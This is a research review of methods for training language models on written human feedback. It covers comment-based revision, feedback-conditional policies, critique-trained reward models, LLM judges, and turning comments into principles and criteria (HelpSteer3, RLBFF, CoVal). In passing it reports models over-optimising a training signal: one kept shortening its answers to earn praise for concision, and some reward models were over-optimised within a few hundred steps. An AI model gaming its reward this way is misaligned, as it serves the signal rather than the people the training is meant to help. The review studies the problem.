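Annotators can provide more information by ranking more answers. A full ranking of nine answers carries up to log₂(9!), or about 18 bits, but only about their order. A comment that identifies one of 32 equally likely faults carries 5 bits about the fault itself, and it can also include the correction.

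Only some of the information in a comment is useful. Its spelling, tone and choice of words add bits without adding anything about the subject. Even the useful part helps only if the learner can use it to produce a better answer.

Scheurer, Campos and colleagues (2023), in *Training Language Models with Language Feedback at Scale*, tested whether models can act on written comments. They gave GPT-3 models of different sizes a sentence containing up to ten offensive words, with an instruction to remove up to three particular ones, and counted how often the result exactly matched the correct sentence. The 175-billion-parameter model succeeded 38.5% of the time, the 6.7-billion-parameter model 8.2%, and the two smallest models less than 2%, so the small models could barely use even a precise comment. The model size needed to use such comments has since fallen considerably, and in 2026 researchers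 successfully trained a model with only 4 billion parameters on written comments.

### An early comparison on the same chatbots

*Learning New Skills after Deployment* (Xu, Ung and colleagues, 2022) compared several kinds of feedback on the same systems. The study is dated, since its main chatbots had about 3 billion parameters and predate ChatGPT, but it shows how much the results depend on the learning method.

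Paid crowdworkers asked chatbots for help with tasks such as finding healthy recipes or choosing gravel for a driveway. They marked each reply as satisfactory or not and, if it was not, wrote what was wrong and chose which part of the system had failed. If the chatbot had searched the internet for the wrong thing, they supplied a better query. If it had overlooked a useful search result, they selected the relevant passage. For other faults, they wrote a better reply. The researchers trained versions of two chatbots, BlenderBot 2 and SeeKeR, on different parts of this feedback, and people then judged the new versions in conversation.

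| Feedback used in training | Good replies, BlenderBot 2 | Good replies, SeeKeR |
|---|---|---|
| None | 33.2% | 49.3% |
| Free-form comments | 37.0% | 51.3% |
| Satisfactory or not | 37.8% | 55.5% |
| Better replies written by users | 40.3% | 52.2% |
| Corrections to each part of the system | 42.0% | 56.7% |
| Corrections to each part, plus satisfactory or not | 47.0% | 59.1% |

Combining corrections with binary votes, without the free-form comments, gave the best result. The comments alone did slightly worse than the votes with BlenderBot 2 and clearly worse with SeeKeR.

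But the votes had the benefit of a better algorithm. The figures for votes in the table come from Director, a method that adds a second output to the model to steer it away from unsuitable words as it writes. With two other methods of learning from the same votes, BlenderBot 2 reached only 36.1% and 36.4%, below the result for comments. The researchers used the comments crudely, training the chatbot to produce the text of each comment, with special markers to distinguish it from ordinary conversation. A chatbot trained this way on the rice comment would practise writing "Ten days is far too long", but not giving a three-day limit. Xu and colleagues thought that a better algorithm might learn more from the comments.

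### Rewriting the answer

*Training Language Models with Language Feedback* (2022) introduced the method of revising an answer in response to a comment and training on the revision, and tested it on summaries of Reddit posts. The researchers wrote 100 comments themselves. For each comment, the largest InstructGPT model produced 20 revisions of the summary. A program represented the comment and each revision as a list of numbers reflecting its meaning, and kept the revision closest to the comment. The researchers then fine-tuned GPT-3 on the 100 revisions kept.

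Human evaluators preferred summaries from the model fine-tuned on the revised summaries to those written by Reddit users 51% of the time, compared with 44% for a model fine-tuned on the unrevised summaries. With only 100 test posts, each figure has a standard error of about five percentage points, so the gap could be due to chance. The revisions are stronger evidence that the comments had an effect. They included points from the comment 72% of the time, compared with 15% when the model tried to improve the summary without seeing the comment.

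In the 2023 study, hired annotators wrote the comments instead of the researchers, and the training set grew to 5,000 posts. The annotators described each summary's most important shortcoming in whatever form they liked. The earlier method of choosing the revision closest in meaning to the comment stopped working, and its choice beat a random one only 48.3% of the time. Scheurer and colleagues attribute this to the greater variety of comments from many annotators. A good revision should be close in meaning to a comment that describes the ideal summary, but it need not resemble a comment such as "this is confusing".

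They replaced it with a question to a language model: does this revision incorporate the comment? The score is the probability of a yes, as a share of the probability of either answer:

$$R = \frac{p(\text{Yes})}{p(\text{Yes}) + p(\text{No})}$$

If the model gives "Yes" a probability of 0.6 and "No" 0.2, the revision scores 0.75. The researchers averaged the scores from five wordings of the question and trained on the highest-scoring of five revisions. That revision beat a random one 56% of the time. Picking the longest revision would have done better, at 65%, so the model was evidently still a poor judge of what evaluators wanted.

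The same annotators had also compared pairs of summaries, so the researchers could combine both kinds of feedback. The comment-trained model wrote 64 summaries of each post, and a reward model trained on the comparisons picked the best. Evaluators preferred these summaries to ones written by the hired annotators about 50.8% of the time, and the combined method did better than either kind of feedback alone. The annotators' summaries were a harder standard than in 2022, because evaluators preferred them to the Reddit users' own 72% of the time. Some of the gain over comments alone probably came from having 64 summaries to choose from. Still, the two kinds of feedback had different uses, since the comments improved the model's writing and the comparisons helped select the best summary.

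### Training one model to comment and another to edit

Scheurer and colleagues' method uses each comment to improve one training answer. In *HelpSteer3*, Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) at Nvidia instead used human comments to train a model that writes new comments. They recruited more than 7,000 annotators from over 80 countries and barred them from using language models. The annotators wrote comments of two to ten sentences on about 82,000 answers, and a separate group used the comments to edit about 14,500 of those answers.

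The team fine-tuned one 70-billion-parameter Llama model to write feedback on answers and another to edit them. When a user asks a question, a third model drafts an answer. The feedback model writes ten comments on the draft, a program discards any that describe the answer as perfectly helpful, and the edit model revises the draft using up to three of the rest.

At first, the edit model returned about 30% of drafts unchanged. Human editors usually keep most of an answer, so a model can predict their edits fairly well by copying the original. To correct this, the team trained a reward model on pairs in which one edit followed the comments and the other either ignored them or changed nothing, then used it to train the edit model with reinforcement learning. Even this comment-based system needed preferences between pairs to work properly.

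The commenting and editing raised Llama 3.3 70B's score on Arena Hard, an automatic benchmark of difficult prompts, from 62.4 to 74.8. A stronger model, Nvidia's Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B, improved from 85.0 to 87.0, a gain about as large as the margin of error. When that model commented on and edited its own answers without special training, it scored 84.6, which suggests that the human comments and edits contributed something the model lacked.

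Wang and colleagues also trained an edit model that never saw the comments. It scored 84.5 on Arena Hard, while an otherwise similar model that saw them scored 86.4. On AlpacaEval, which has easier prompts, the model without comments scored higher, 67.4 to 64.4. The researchers conclude that only hard questions need detailed criticism, although the difference on Arena Hard is small.

The improved answers can also be used as training data. After fine-tuning on answers from an expanded version of the system, Llama 3.3 70B scored 88.8 without any comments or editing at the time of use. The model that had learned from human comments wrote the comments behind this result. In a small human check of the expanded system, Nvidia's annotators compared its answers with the originals on 44 usable prompts and rated 16 better, 7 worse and 21 about the same. Chance alone would produce a split at least that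 uneven about 9% of the time.

### Putting the comment in the prompt

Luo and colleagues use comments without asking anyone to revise an answer. They place the comment before the user's question and train the model to produce the answer that received it. If annotators criticized the ten-day rice answer, the model learns to give that answer when it sees their criticism and a better one when it sees praise. After training, the developer puts praise in front of every question.

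They call the resulting model a feedback-conditional policy. For a prompt $x$, an answer $o$ and a comment $c$, the ideal version satisfies

$$\pi_\theta(o \mid x, c) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(o \mid x)\; p_{\text{env}}(c \mid x, o)$$

The first term on the right is the probability that the original model would write the answer, and the second is the probability that the answer would receive the comment. Suppose the original model gives the ten-day answer 80% of the time and the three-day answer 20%. Reviewers write "accurate and clear" about 10% of the ten-day answers and 60% of the three-day ones. The products are 0.08 and 0.12, so a model given "accurate and clear" before the question should give the three-day answer 60% of the time. In practice, ordinary fine-tuning on answers and their comments leads towards the same result without anyone calculating these probabilities.

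In a second stage, the model answers new questions with praise in the prompt. A reviewer then writes a comment on each answer, and training pairs the answer with that comment. If the model gives the ten-day answer when prompted with praise, the reviewer criticizes it, and the model learns to associate that answer with criticism.

Luo and colleagues tested the method on a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, mostly with maths problems. GPT-5-nano, a small OpenAI model, wrote all the comments, with no human contributions. It also provided the scores for a comparison model trained with GRPO. Average accuracy on five maths tests rose from 27.0% to 28.8% after the first stage and 38.7% after the second. The comparison model reached 38.4%. On general reasoning, the method scored 47.8%, compared with 47.5% for the best score-based alternative. In these tests, comments worked about as well as scores.

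The model learned what the comments meant. On one maths test, it got 68.5% right with praise in the prompt and 17.1% with harsh criticism. But comments about length made training unstable. When the praise included "concise", the model wrote shorter answers, received more praise for concision, and shortened its answers further. The researchers had to remove such comments. A model can evidently over-optimise for written praise, much as it can for a score.

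The method also depended on scores more than the paper's title suggests. The researchers used GPT-5-nano's numerical scores to decide which comments counted as praise. For the first stage, they checked the answers and chose one right and one wrong answer to each problem to receive comments. Someone applying the method to advice or fiction would need another way to make these choices.

### Teaching a reward model from comments

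The remaining approach keeps the reward model and uses comments to improve it. *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback* (Ye and Benton, 2026) considers tasks that an expert can judge well but only slowly. A reward model grades most of the answers during training. At intervals, the expert writes a detailed critique of some recent answers and gives each a score out of 100. The researchers update the reward model from the critiques, and training continues.

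They tested this in two settings, training Qwen3-8B to write short stories of about 1,000 words and Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model, to plan the first experiment for research proposals in AI alignment. In each setting, the reward model started as a copy of the model being trained. Stronger models gave the judgments in place of human experts, with Claude Opus 4.1 judging the stories and Claude Opus 4.5 the experiment plans.

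To see how well the method could work, Ye and Benton first trained each model directly on the expert's scores, using on the order of 100,000 of them. This raised the average score by 39 points for stories and 18 for plans. They then measured what share of this gain each cheaper method recovered. For example, a method that raised the story score by about 14 points recovered 35%.

| Method | Stories (Qwen3-8B) | Experiment plans (Haiku 4.5) |
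|---|---|---|
| Reward model with no expert comments | 8% | 39% |
| Expert comments turned into a rubric for the reward model | Up to 35%, with about 50 times fewer expert judgments | About 35%, with about 30 times fewer |
| Reward model fine-tuned on expert comments, smaller samples | About 80%, with up to 20 times fewer | 100%, with 10 times fewer |
| Reward model fine-tuned on expert comments, larger samples | 100%, with 3 times fewer | 100% |

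The rubrics required very few resources, but they helped only with the stories. For the experiment plans, the reward model did no better with them than without them. Most of the benefit for stories came in the first round, and later revisions of the rubric added little.

Fine-tuning the reward model worked much better, but it needed a lot of feedback to get started. A small number of critiques made the reward model agree less with the expert. The smallest successful story run began with 3,000 judgments and added 1,500 at each update, which is far fewer than 100,000 but far more than the 100 comments in the 2022 summary experiment.

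To test whether the comments mattered, Ye and Benton trained another reward model for the stories on the expert's scores alone, using as many judgments as in the largest run. After every update, over-optimisation began within 200 training steps. The reward model trained on full critiques was much more robust, and they updated it only every 800 steps. They did not repeat this test with the experiment plans.

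The reward model trained on critiques wrote out its reasoning before giving a score, while the one trained on scores produced a number directly, so some of the extra robustness may come from the reasoning and not from the information in the comments. Another result favors the comments, though. A reward model given the expert's critiques without the scores learned just as well as one given both, and recovered about 80% of the gain in the story setting.

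Ye and Benton ran each method only once or twice, and they acknowledge that a language model is a simplified substitute for a human expert. Opus also judged the final results. A recovery of 100% therefore means Opus rated the answers as highly as those of a model trained directly on its scores. It doesn't show that a novelist or an alignment researcher would agree.

In *Training LLM Judges from Language Feedback via Position-Selective Self-Distillation*, Hong, Yu and colleagues (2026) used human comments to train LLM judges. Their data came from a HelpSteer3 preference dataset in which annotators explained each choice in a sentence or two. The usual way to train a judge on such data is to reward it for choosing the same answer as the annotator. But a judge can pick the right answer for the wrong reason and still get the reward.

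Hong and colleagues ran two copies of the same model. The student read the prompt and both answers, then wrote its reasoning and verdict. The teacher also saw the annotator's rationale. At each word or piece of a word, training moved the student's probabilities for what comes next towards the teacher's:

$$L = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \text{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid s_t)\,\|\,\pi(\cdot \mid s_t, z)\big)$$

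Here $s_t$ is the text up to position $t$, $z$ is the rationale, $T$ is the length of the student's text, and KL (Kullback-Leibler divergence) measures how much the two sets of probabilities differ. A teacher given R-117's rationale is more likely to name safety as a criterion. The student learns to do the same without access to the rationale.

Hong and colleagues then trained on only 30% of the positions in each text, choosing those where the rationale most increased, or least reduced, the teacher's uncertainty. The rationale narrowed the teacher's prediction to one word at some positions and made more words plausible at others. In one example of the second kind, the student was about to judge a story on "originality", but the rationale stressed verifiable facts, and the teacher's predictions included "correctness" and "fidelity". The researchers suspected that the first kind of position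 taught the student to memorize words and the second to understand criteria. The table gives accuracy for the larger of their two models, which has 30 billion parameters.

| Test | Reward for the right verdict | Rationales, all positions | Rationales, selected positions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 74.1% | 76.7% | 80.5% |
| Factuality | 71.8% | 78.5% | 79.2% |
| Focus | 80.0% | 86.3% | 85.7% |
| Maths (RewardBench 2) | 87.4% | 81.4% | 84.2% |
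| Average over two full benchmarks | 80.3% | 80.2% | 82.5% |

The rationales helped most where judges had to decide what mattered in an answer. In maths, where correctness is the obvious criterion, the ordinary reward worked as well or better. On average, the rationales gave the larger model no advantage until the researchers chose which positions to learn from. Leaving out 70% of positions at random didn't help, so the gain depended on the selection rule. The data already contained the useful information, but the simpler training method could not make good use of it.

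The researchers had each judge pick the best of eight pieces of creative writing, and Claude Sonnet 5 compared the picks with reference answers. The picks of the judge trained on selected positions won 63.2% of the time, compared with 55.6% for the judge trained on verdicts. The researchers did not train a chatbot with these judges.

### Vague, uneven and hard to weigh

Critics of free-form feedback object that many comments are too vague to use. An annotator who writes "not very good" provides little more information than a thumbs-down. When Nvidia's researchers trained a feedback model on human comments, only about two of the ten comments it wrote on a typical answer suggested something to improve. They then generated more comments and favored those containing words such as "however" and "lack". Hong and colleagues likewise warn that their method may not help when a rationale is generic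 or omits the deciding criterion.

Luo and colleagues tested how much the benefit of training on comments falls when the comments are vague. They had GPT-5-nano write two comments on each answer, one in the casual style of an ordinary user and one in the precise style of a professional reviewer. Average maths accuracy rose from 27.0% for the original model to 32.8% after training on the user-style comments and 35.3% after training on the reviewer-style comments. The casual comments therefore gave about 70% of the improvement that the precise ones did, which is encouraging for developers who have plenty of user comments and few expert ones. But the same model wrote both kinds, and its comments may still reflect the right answer when it imitates a casual user, whereas real users can be mistaken about the facts or annoyed about something else.

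Vague comments harm some training methods much more than others. When the researchers used the same sort of brief comments for critique fine-tuning, which trains a model to write critiques, the model's maths accuracy fell to 9.1%, far below where it started.

Comments are also uneven, because annotators notice different things and take different amounts of care. To reduce this, HelpSteer3 required every comment to begin by rating the answer as not, slightly, partially, mostly or perfectly helpful. Three to five people commented on each answer, and the team kept the three comments whose opening ratings agreed most, having found in early comments that the outlier was usually mistaken. This rule could still remove the most valuable comment. If four annotators found the rice answer perfectly helpful and a fifth noticed the ten days, the team would discard the fifth comment.

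People who act on comments have their own incentives. Some of Nvidia's editors ignored the comments and changed whatever they thought needed changing. Their edits shortened answers by 122 characters on average, while edits that followed the comments lengthened them by about 33. Wang and colleagues point out that deleting text is easier than writing it, which gives editors a reason to cut. An editor who only cuts can remove the ten-day limit but can't supply the correct one. The team also didn't record which comments each editor used, so an important part of the link between comment and edit is a language model's guess based on the editor's summary of the changes.

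The hardest problem may be deciding how much each comment should count. In theory, Scheurer and colleagues' method gives more weight to better revisions and corrects for how likely the process was to produce each one. They couldn't calculate that likelihood, so they treated it as constant, assuming high-quality human comments. They then kept one revision per post, so a careless comment contributed as much to training as a careful one.

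Ye and Benton's reward model turns comments into numbers, but the weights it gives to plot, style or coherence are hidden in its parameters, whereas a rubric's weights can be read directly. A developer who trains directly on comments has no explicit weights to set or show to others, unless someone first extracts explicit criteria from the comments, as researchers later did with HelpSteer3.

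## The case for writing comments first and structuring them afterwards

A third view is that annotators should write what they think and somebody else should turn their words into structured records later. Supporters hope to keep the openness of free-form comments while still giving developers something they can count and weigh. This approach depends on keeping each structured item linked to the words it came from, because otherwise nobody can check or redo the conversion.

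Written reasons help even a developer who mainly wants preferences. *Whose Values, Which Contexts, and What Signals?* (2026) notes that people judging answers to cultural questions may choose one for its fluency or formatting rather than its values, so it links each judgment to stated principles and reasons.

### Turning comments into yes-or-no questions

In *RLBFF* (Reinforcement Learning with Binary Flexible Feedback), Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) converted the HelpSteer3 comments, which the same Nvidia group had collected earlier. Each converted item has a prompt, an answer, a principle such as "accuracy of information", and a yes or no for whether the answer satisfies the principle. The researchers wanted the principle to be explicit because people approve of things for different reasons. On some Reddit forums the most popular comment is the funniest one, while on a maths forum it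 tends to be the correct one. The researchers preferred yes or no to a scale because annotators would struggle to agree on where "concise" ends and "very concise" begins.

DeepSeek V3, an open model, read each comment and listed the principles the annotator had applied. For each principle it had to quote a supporting passage and then answer yes, no or partially. From R-117's comment on the rice answer, it might have produced this:

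| Principle | Supporting passage | Satisfied? |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of information | "Ten days is far too long for cooked rice" | No |
| Food safety | "could make someone ill" | No |
| Usefulness of storage advice | "Keep the advice about cooling it quickly" | Yes |

In early trials without quotations, the model often invented principles that the annotator had never mentioned. When the model supplied a quotation, a program searched the comment for the quoted words, scored the closest match from 0 to 100, and rejected the principle unless the score was above 60. This removed 2.2% of principles. The check catches invented quotations and tolerates small changes of wording, but it doesn't test whether the quotation supports the verdict. If the model had quoted "Ten days is far too long" and then answered yes to accuracy, the item would have passed.

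Quotation rules may help human readers too. In *From Sycophantic Consensus to Pluralistic Repair* (2026), people classified the reasons behind chatbots' changes of position. Their agreement (kappa) rose from 0.52 in a pilot to 0.74 after the researchers required a verbatim quotation for any change classed as "principled". But the researchers introduced two other rules at the same time, so the quotation rule may explain only part of the increase.

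Wang and colleagues then deleted every principle called "helpfulness" (4.5% of the total), because all HelpSteer3 annotators had to open with a helpfulness rating. They also deleted the 13.8% marked "partially", reasoning that the word could mean anything from 10% to 90%. Of the remaining principles, 64.6% were marked "yes" and 35.4% "no".

The last filter looked for agreement between the annotators who had commented on the same answer. One person's "correctness" may be another's "accuracy of information", so the researchers used an embedding model, which represents a phrase as a list of numbers reflecting its meaning. They compared two phrases, with lists $u$ and $v$, by cosine similarity:

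$$\cos(u,v)=\frac{u\cdot v}{\lVert u\rVert\,\lVert v\rVert}$$

Identical lists score 1. A principle was kept only if every other annotator's comments had yielded at least one principle with a similarity to it above 0.8.

The model extracted about 1.2 million principles, of which about 100,000 remained after filtering, or 33,000 counting the three annotators' matching versions as one. The agreement filter removed most of them, since the earlier steps removed only about a fifth. Comments that still had any principles had 1.27 on average. HelpSteer3 contains up to three comments on each of about 82,000 answers, so roughly two thirds of the comments contributed nothing to the final data.

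Three volunteers checked 126 of the extracted principles against the original comments. For 112 of them (88.9%), at least two volunteers judged the principle and its yes-or-no label faithful to the comment. Agreement among the volunteers was only moderate, with a Fleiss' kappa (a version of kappa for more than two people) of 0.447. Kappa may be low partly because the volunteers rarely found a fault. If each volunteer approved about 90% of the items, a kappa of 0.447 would correspond to raw agreement of about 90%.

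The check covered only principles the model extracted, so it doesn't measure how many points the model missed. About one in nine failed the check, which took place either after all the filtering or before some of it.

### What the principles added to a reward model

The researchers fine-tuned Llama 3.3 70B to answer yes or no when given a prompt, an answer and a principle. The reward is

$$R=\ln P(\text{Yes})-\ln P(\text{No})$$

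If the model gives "Yes" a probability of 0.9 and "No" 0.1, the reward is ln 9, or about 2.2. Equal probabilities give a reward of zero. Unlike a Bradley-Terry score, the reward therefore has a meaning for a single answer. A developer can also change the principle after training, for example by asking about food safety in one test and brevity in the next.

For comparison, the team trained a Bradley-Terry model on human preferences between the same answers to the same prompts. They also trained a model on one fixed principle, helpfulness, taken from the ratings at the start of the comments. The table shows accuracy on two tests that mostly measure whether a reward model can tell correct answers from incorrect ones.

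| Reward model | RM-Bench | JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry, trained on preferences | 78.5% | 68.9% |
| Trained on helpfulness only | 79.9% | 71.4% |
| Trained on extracted principles, tested with "accuracy of information" throughout | 81.9% | 70.9% |
| Trained on extracted principles, tested with a different principle for each category | 83.6% | 76.3% |

The full method beat Bradley-Terry by 5.1 points on RM-Bench and 7.4 on JudgeBench. Much of the JudgeBench gain came from choosing a principle for each category at test time. With accuracy as the only principle, the lead shrank to 2 points, within the margin of error for a test with a few hundred questions. Wang and colleagues say they chose the principle that best describes each category, yet they used "ethical compliance" for JudgeBench's reasoning questions, and it is hard to see the connection. A developer with a new task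 would have to choose a principle without knowing which one works.

The gains were also smaller with a smaller model. With an 8-billion-parameter Llama, the extracted principles beat Bradley-Terry by only 1.1 points on each test.

The team then used a reward model trained on the principles to train Qwen3-32B. Qwen's score on Arena Hard v2, a newer and harder version of Arena Hard, rose from 44.0 to 55.6, compared with 47.5 when it was trained with the Bradley-Terry model. But the principle-trained reward model, unlike the Bradley-Terry model, also wrote out its reasoning before each verdict, so the result doesn't isolate the contribution of the principles.

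*Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) uses the same HelpSteer3 data without reducing the comments to yes or no. A model compares two answers and writes a critique. It receives no reward for the wrong verdict, 1 for the right one, and a bonus if its core arguments sufficiently match the human's. The similarity measure, F1, combines the share of the model's arguments that the human also made with the share of the human's arguments that the model also made. If the human made two arguments and the model made those two plus a third, the shares are 2/3 and 1, and F1 is 0.8, above the 0.5 needed for the bonus. After about 70 training steps, models trained with the bonus consistently did better than models rewarded only for the verdict.

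Developers can even structure text that users didn't write as feedback. *WildReward* (2026) draws on WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations, where a user who replies "that can't be right" is in effect judging the previous answer. Its automated pipeline extracted 186,000 feedback records from such replies and used them to train a reward model without any preference pairs. Users didn't have to fill in a form, but they had no way to learn how the pipeline interpreted their replies.

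### Criteria from a thousand participants

Nvidia paid its annotators to judge quality, whereas OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) describes an attempt to use written reasons where people differ over values. OpenAI recruited about 1,000 people in 19 countries and showed them invented prompts on contested subjects, such as whether a universal basic income would help the US economy. Participants ranked four answers to each prompt and explained their choices, in their own language if they preferred. OpenAI compared the results with its Model Spec, the document that sets out how its models should behave.

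*CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026) contains the criteria from this study. After ranking the answers to a prompt, each participant rated six ready-made criteria from −10 (avoid this) to +10 (do this), and could then write and rate their own. This is only partly a case of writing first, and the researchers acknowledge that the ready-made criteria may have influenced what people wrote. Participants never saw each other's criteria, so each criterion they wrote has only its author's rating.

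The written reasons can change how a reader interprets the structured fields. The dataset's Hugging Face page shows responses to a prompt about whether people should stop eating beef. One participant marked all four answers unacceptable, including one that only lists considerations on both sides, and gave the reason "we all deserve good things". The participant may have been objecting to the idea of giving up beef rather than to the answers.

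Other researchers have already reused these fields. *Where Should Society Draw the Line?* (2026) treats each "unacceptable" mark in CoVal as a vote of disapproval and uses the rankings to estimate how much each voter likes each answer. Under that rule, the beef participant counts as disapproving of every answer. The raw data keep the participant's reason beside the marks, so anyone who doubts this interpretation can check it and try another.

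Hitzig and colleagues used language models to remove entries such as "+1" and "I like this", along with criteria that were contradictory, unclear or irrelevant. This left 986 prompts and about 15,000 criteria, which the researchers released in two versions. CoVal-full keeps the criteria as participants wrote them, including spelling mistakes, and attaches every rating. CoVal-core has at most four criteria per prompt. Language models and human reviewers produced it by rewriting negative criteria as positive instructions, merging similar ones, and selecting the highest-rated criteria that did not conflict.

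In the basic income example, several requests for evidence became a single instruction to cite real trials and academic studies. One participant suggested that payments should cover food but not all bills, to preserve the incentive to work, and this became part of a broader criterion about work incentives. A reader can work out these connections by comparing the two versions, but the data do not record them. Each full criterion has its own identifier and each rating has the participant's code, while a core criterion is only text. The core version therefore loses the recorded link to the full criteria, which this view depends on.

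### How much one person's criterion counts

To score an answer with CoVal-full, the researchers add up the contributions of the criteria it meets. Each contribution is

$$c=\bar r\,n^{1/4}$$

where $\bar r$ is the mean rating and $n$ the number of people who rated the criterion. They then divide the total by the highest achievable score. The fourth root gives more weight to criteria with more ratings, but the weight grows slowly: 16 raters count twice as much as one, and 81 raters three times as much. An invented set of ratings for the rice question shows the effect.

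| Criterion | Raters | Mean rating | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gives a safe time limit (ready-made) | 16 | +8 | 8 × 2 = 16 |
| Opens with a joke (ready-made) | 16 | −3 | −3 × 2 = −6 |
| Warns that reheating can't make old rice safe (written in) | 1 | +10 | 10 × 1 = 10 |

The highest achievable score is 26, for an answer that gives the limit and the warning and leaves out the joke. An answer with only the limit scores 16/26, or 0.62, and one with only the warning scores 10/26, or 0.38. A written-in criterion can contribute at most 10, however important it is, and any ready-made criterion with 16 raters outweighs it once their mean rating passes 5.

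Yet a rater who writes in a criterion has more influence through it than through the ready-made ones. If one of the 16 raters changes a rating for a ready-made criterion from 0 to 10, the mean rises by 0.625 and the contribution by 1.25. Writing a new criterion and giving it a 10 adds eight times as much. CoVal-full also does not merge duplicates, so repeated criteria add to the score. Four of the 13 criteria shown for the basic income prompt are differently worded requests for data or examples from places that have tried such a policy, and an answer that includes them earns credit four times.

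CoVal-core avoids this complication by counting each criterion equally. An answer that meets three of the four scores 0.75.

A second study tested whether the scores predict what people prefer. It covered 140 prompts and had 982 participants, 685 of whom had taken part in the first study. For each prompt, they ranked three answers: the first study's favorite, a version rewritten to meet more of the CoVal-full criteria, and a version rewritten only to be more helpful and clear. When two answers had different scores, participants preferred the higher-scoring one a little over 60% of the time, and the scores predicted their choices better when the gap was larger.

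The researchers also averaged the participants' rankings into one order per prompt. CoVal-full put pairs of answers in the same order as the crowd 75% of the time, and CoVal-core 76%. These percentages are higher than the figure for individual choices partly because averaging hides disagreement. If 65% of people preferred the first answer in every pair, a score that always matched the crowd would still predict only 65% of individual choices.

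On the first study's own answers, the corresponding figures were just 61% and 58%. Hitzig and colleagues caution against comparing the two studies directly because the answers differed. The first study's figures may be lower because OpenAI had written its answers to represent opposing opinions, while the second study compared an answer with two improved versions of itself. Written criteria may be better at predicting which version of an answer people prefer than which side of an argument they take.

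### From marked passages to rewritten answers

In *RLBFF*, a model found the structure in the comments. In *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans*, CH-Wang, Svegliato and colleagues (2025) had people do this before the main data collection. Three annotators read 100 answers, marked passages they liked or disliked, and explained each mark in a phrase or sentence. The researchers grouped these explanations into themes, which became 20 checkboxes for liked passages and 19 for disliked ones. Four new annotators then marked passages and ticked reasons, adding their own words when no box fitted. They also chose the better answer in each pair.

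Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct wrote each answer using a supplied document, such as a restaurant review or a news story. Annotators marked an average of 4.7 disliked passages per answer but only 0.5 liked ones. The same model then rewrote each answer from left to right, fixing one disliked passage at a time.

In the rice answer, an annotator might mark "ten days" as factually wrong and the reheating advice as lacking detail. The first rewrite changes the time limit to three days, and the second also explains how to reheat the rice thoroughly. This gives two preference pairs: the first rewrite is preferred to the original, and the second rewrite to the first. The first pair differs only in the time limit, so a model can't mistake it for a preference for shorter answers. The researchers obtained 1,303 pairs from 277 answers and trained the Llama model directly on them.

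The researchers compared several ways of building the pairs. They then had human judges compare the resulting models on 40 new prompts and summarized the judgments as Elo scores, which are also used to rate chess players.

| Training data | Elo score |
|---|---|
| None (original model) | 1383 |
| Ordinary comparisons between two answers | 1465 |
| Original answer against its first edit | 1525 |
| Original answer against its final rewrite | 1612 |
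| Every step, cut to the same number of pairs as the other methods | 1620 |
| Every step, all 1,303 pairs | 1634 |

The best method scored 169 points higher than ordinary comparisons, which means that judges would prefer its model's answer about 73% of the time. The 95% confidence interval for the gap is wide, from 4 to 247 points, because it rests on only 263 human comparisons across all the models. An automatic judge that made 2,898 comparisons found a larger gap with a much narrower interval. Training on only the original and the final rewrite did nearly as well as including the intermediate steps.

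Unlike in ordinary comparisons, no person confirms that a rewrite is better than what it replaced. If the annotator ticks "factually wrong" without giving the right figure, the model has to supply one, and it could replace one wrong figure with another, such as ten days with seven. CH-Wang and colleagues acknowledge that they can't tell how much a rewrite improves an answer, and that some intermediate versions may even be worse because their style or aims have become inconsistent. One standard training method also failed badly on the step-by-step pairs, so they used another. A different task, such as tutoring or programming, would need different checkboxes.

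### What filtering removes

All three projects discard some of what people wrote or decide how much of it to use, and they treat disagreement very differently. Nvidia's filter requires all the annotators to mention a similar principle. Suppose three people comment on the rice answer and each has an independent 50% chance of mentioning the ten days. At least one will mention it 87.5% of the time, but all three will mention it only 12.5% of the time. If each person's chance is 30%, all three will mention it less than 3% of the time. Like HelpSteer3's earlier rule for choosing comments, the filter favors obvious faults over those that only one person notices.

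CH-Wang and colleagues found that annotators agreed moderately on which answer was better (kappa 0.47) but almost not at all on which passages to mark or which boxes to tick. The instructions did not ask annotators to mark every fault, so someone who left a passage unmarked might still have agreed with a colleague who marked it. The researchers did not filter for consensus, and Nvidia's rule would have removed most of their data. They regard the variation as information about the range of human preferences.

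Wang and colleagues chose their filter because they had plenty of principles and wanted to avoid training on a single annotator's opinion, even if this meant losing some correct principles. Lowering the similarity threshold to 0.7 increased the data from 33,000 items to 95,000 but reduced accuracy on JudgeBench from 76.3% to 72.3%. Raising it to 0.9 left 11,000 items and reduced accuracy to 73.7%.

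This is good evidence that some filtering helps on questions with right answers. It is weaker evidence of how filtering affects minority opinions, because a model could not score higher on the tests by preserving them. PrincipleBench, the team's own test of specific principles, uses only labels on which all three annotators agreed.

Comparing the two CoVal versions shows what consensus leaves out when people disagree about values. One prompt comes from a manager who thinks women are too emotional to lead and wants to avoid hiring them without being sued. Participants rated two conflicting criteria positively on average, one that the answer should state a clear moral objection and another that it should keep a neutral tone without scolding. CoVal-core contains neither. Its criteria include a legal warning and an instruction to challenge the stereotype, but they don't show that participants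 favored both a moral objection and a neutral tone. Hitzig and colleagues acknowledge that the core version often reflects the dominant views in their sample.

CoVal-full keeps both criteria, but it averages people's ratings of each one, which can still hide a dispute. If eight people rate a criterion +10 and eight rate it −10, the mean is zero and the criterion contributes nothing, as if nobody had cared about it. The researchers respond that no method of combining preferences is neutral, and that a single score for a divided group always reflects some compromise. They suggest reporting separate results for subgroups or with different weights, and they published the individual ratings so that others could do this.

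The core version predicted the crowd's order as well as the full version did, and the two orders agreed on about 90% of pairs. A developer who only wants to predict the average preference therefore loses little by using the core version alone. Predicting the average is the wrong test for anyone who wants to know who disagreed and why.

### Who interprets the comment

A model that converts comments determines what counts as a reason, which reasons mean the same thing, and which are too unclear to keep. The people who write its instructions also influence the results. Wang and colleagues removed the examples from their extraction prompt because the examples strongly biased the principles the model found.

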